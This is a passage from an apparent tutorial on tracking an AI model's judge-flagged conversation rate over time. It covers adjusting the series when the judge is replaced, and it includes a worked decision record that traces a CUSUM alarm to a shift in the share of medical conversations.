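|---|---|---|
| Parallel run only | 11.4 points | 1.3 |
| Time series model only | 10.7 points | 3.0 |
| Both | 11.2 points | 1.1 |

The parallel run measured the jump much more precisely than the model alone, which has to separate the jump from real changes in opinion around the same date. The model's estimates also moved visibly during the first six months after the switch, though less when they included the parallel run. A company that splices its series without a parallel run should treat the result as provisional for some time.

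To adjust the old figures, van den Brakel and colleagues used

new-scale rate = p + Δ × p(100 − p) ÷ [q(100 − q)],

where p is the old percentage for a given month, Δ the jump, and q the old method's average percentage during the parallel run. The adjustment is largest when p is 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%. It usually keeps the results within that range, but not if the jump is very large. An alternative that guaranteed this sometimes moved the indicator in the opposite direction to the parallel run, so they rejected it.

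Suppose the company replaces its judge. During a parallel run, the old judge flags 2.0% of conversations and the new one flags 2.6%. The table compares this formula with adding 0.6 percentage points to every old figure.

| Old judge's rate on a past day | Adjusted by the formula | Adjusted by adding 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 4.0% | 5.2% | 4.6% |

The right method depends on why the judges differ. If the new judge catches more real violations, the difference should grow with the number of violations, as in the formula. If it wrongly flags a steady share of acceptable conversations, adding a constant fits better. The company can find out which is happening by having both judges score conversations from days with unusually low and high rates.

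Judges have an advantage over surveys because the old and new judges can score the same conversations. Over four weeks, they would both score 56,000. If the new judge flags 1.0% of these that the old judge did not, and doesn't flag 0.4% that the old judge did, the estimated jump in the flag rate is 0.6 percentage points. The standard error is only about 0.05 points, assuming the conversations are independent.

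The company should splice only when the measurement has changed. If it replaces the assistant's model, it can still measure the difference with a parallel run, sending some users to each version. But raising the old figures to match would erase a real change in behaviour from the record. In an earlier paper on survey redesigns, van den Brakel, Smith and Compton also cover ways to prepare people who use the data, so that a change doesn't surprise them and they can correct for it in their own systems. For the company, this means telling everyone who uses the dashboard before the switch and keeping the unadjusted figures available.

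### The company's decision record

NHS England and NHS Improvement advise staff to mark changes on the chart, so later readers don't have to guess what caused a new pattern. A dated record can add the evidence and reasons. Suppose the company's baseline covers July 2 to August 30, 2026, the rate then rises to 2.6%, and a CUSUM chart adjusted for autocorrelation raises an alarm almost four weeks later.

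| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2026 | CUSUM alarm. Estimated start August 31, uncertain by about five weeks. Cause unknown. | Keep the 2.0% baseline. Label the days since August 31 as provisional and stop automatic updates. Review on October 9, October 23 and November 20. |
| October 9 | 39 days average 2.6%. A medical supplier became a customer on August 31, and the medical share rose from 10% to 25%. Rates within each type are unchanged. Rescoring and replay show no change in the judge or the assistant. | Relabel as a level shift. Expect 2.6%, with the old spread and weekly pattern. |
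| October 23 | The rate is still 2.6%, and the spread looks the same. | No change. |
| November 20 | 11 full weeks, September 4 to November 19, average 2.6% with a standard error of 0.12. The standardised rate is still 2.0%. Reviewers confirmed one dangerous medical answer in the latest week. | Replace the overall baseline with one from those 11 weeks. Keep the separate baselines for medical and other conversations. Archive the old baseline as the frozen reference. |
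| February 19, 2027 | To be added. | Next scheduled review. |

On October 9, the statistic for the change is 7.1 after correction for autocorrelation, just above Boot and Pick's threshold. The breakdown by type is stronger evidence. The company could have found some event near August 31 whatever caused the change, but the earlier calculation shows that the larger medical share would also produce a rise to exactly 2.6%.

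The standardised rate has not moved, so none of the 1.0-point drift allowance has been used. The medical answers still need work, as the judge now flags about 28 medical conversations a day, up from 11. The product manager accepts 2.6% as the expected rate only while the team improves those answers. The record also lists the events that would reopen the decision. If the medical supplier leaves, the company will restore the archived baseline after checking that the rate has returned to 2.0%. If the rate for medical conversations rises above its own baseline of 5.6%, the company will treat that as a new alarm, even if the overall rate stays at 2.6%.
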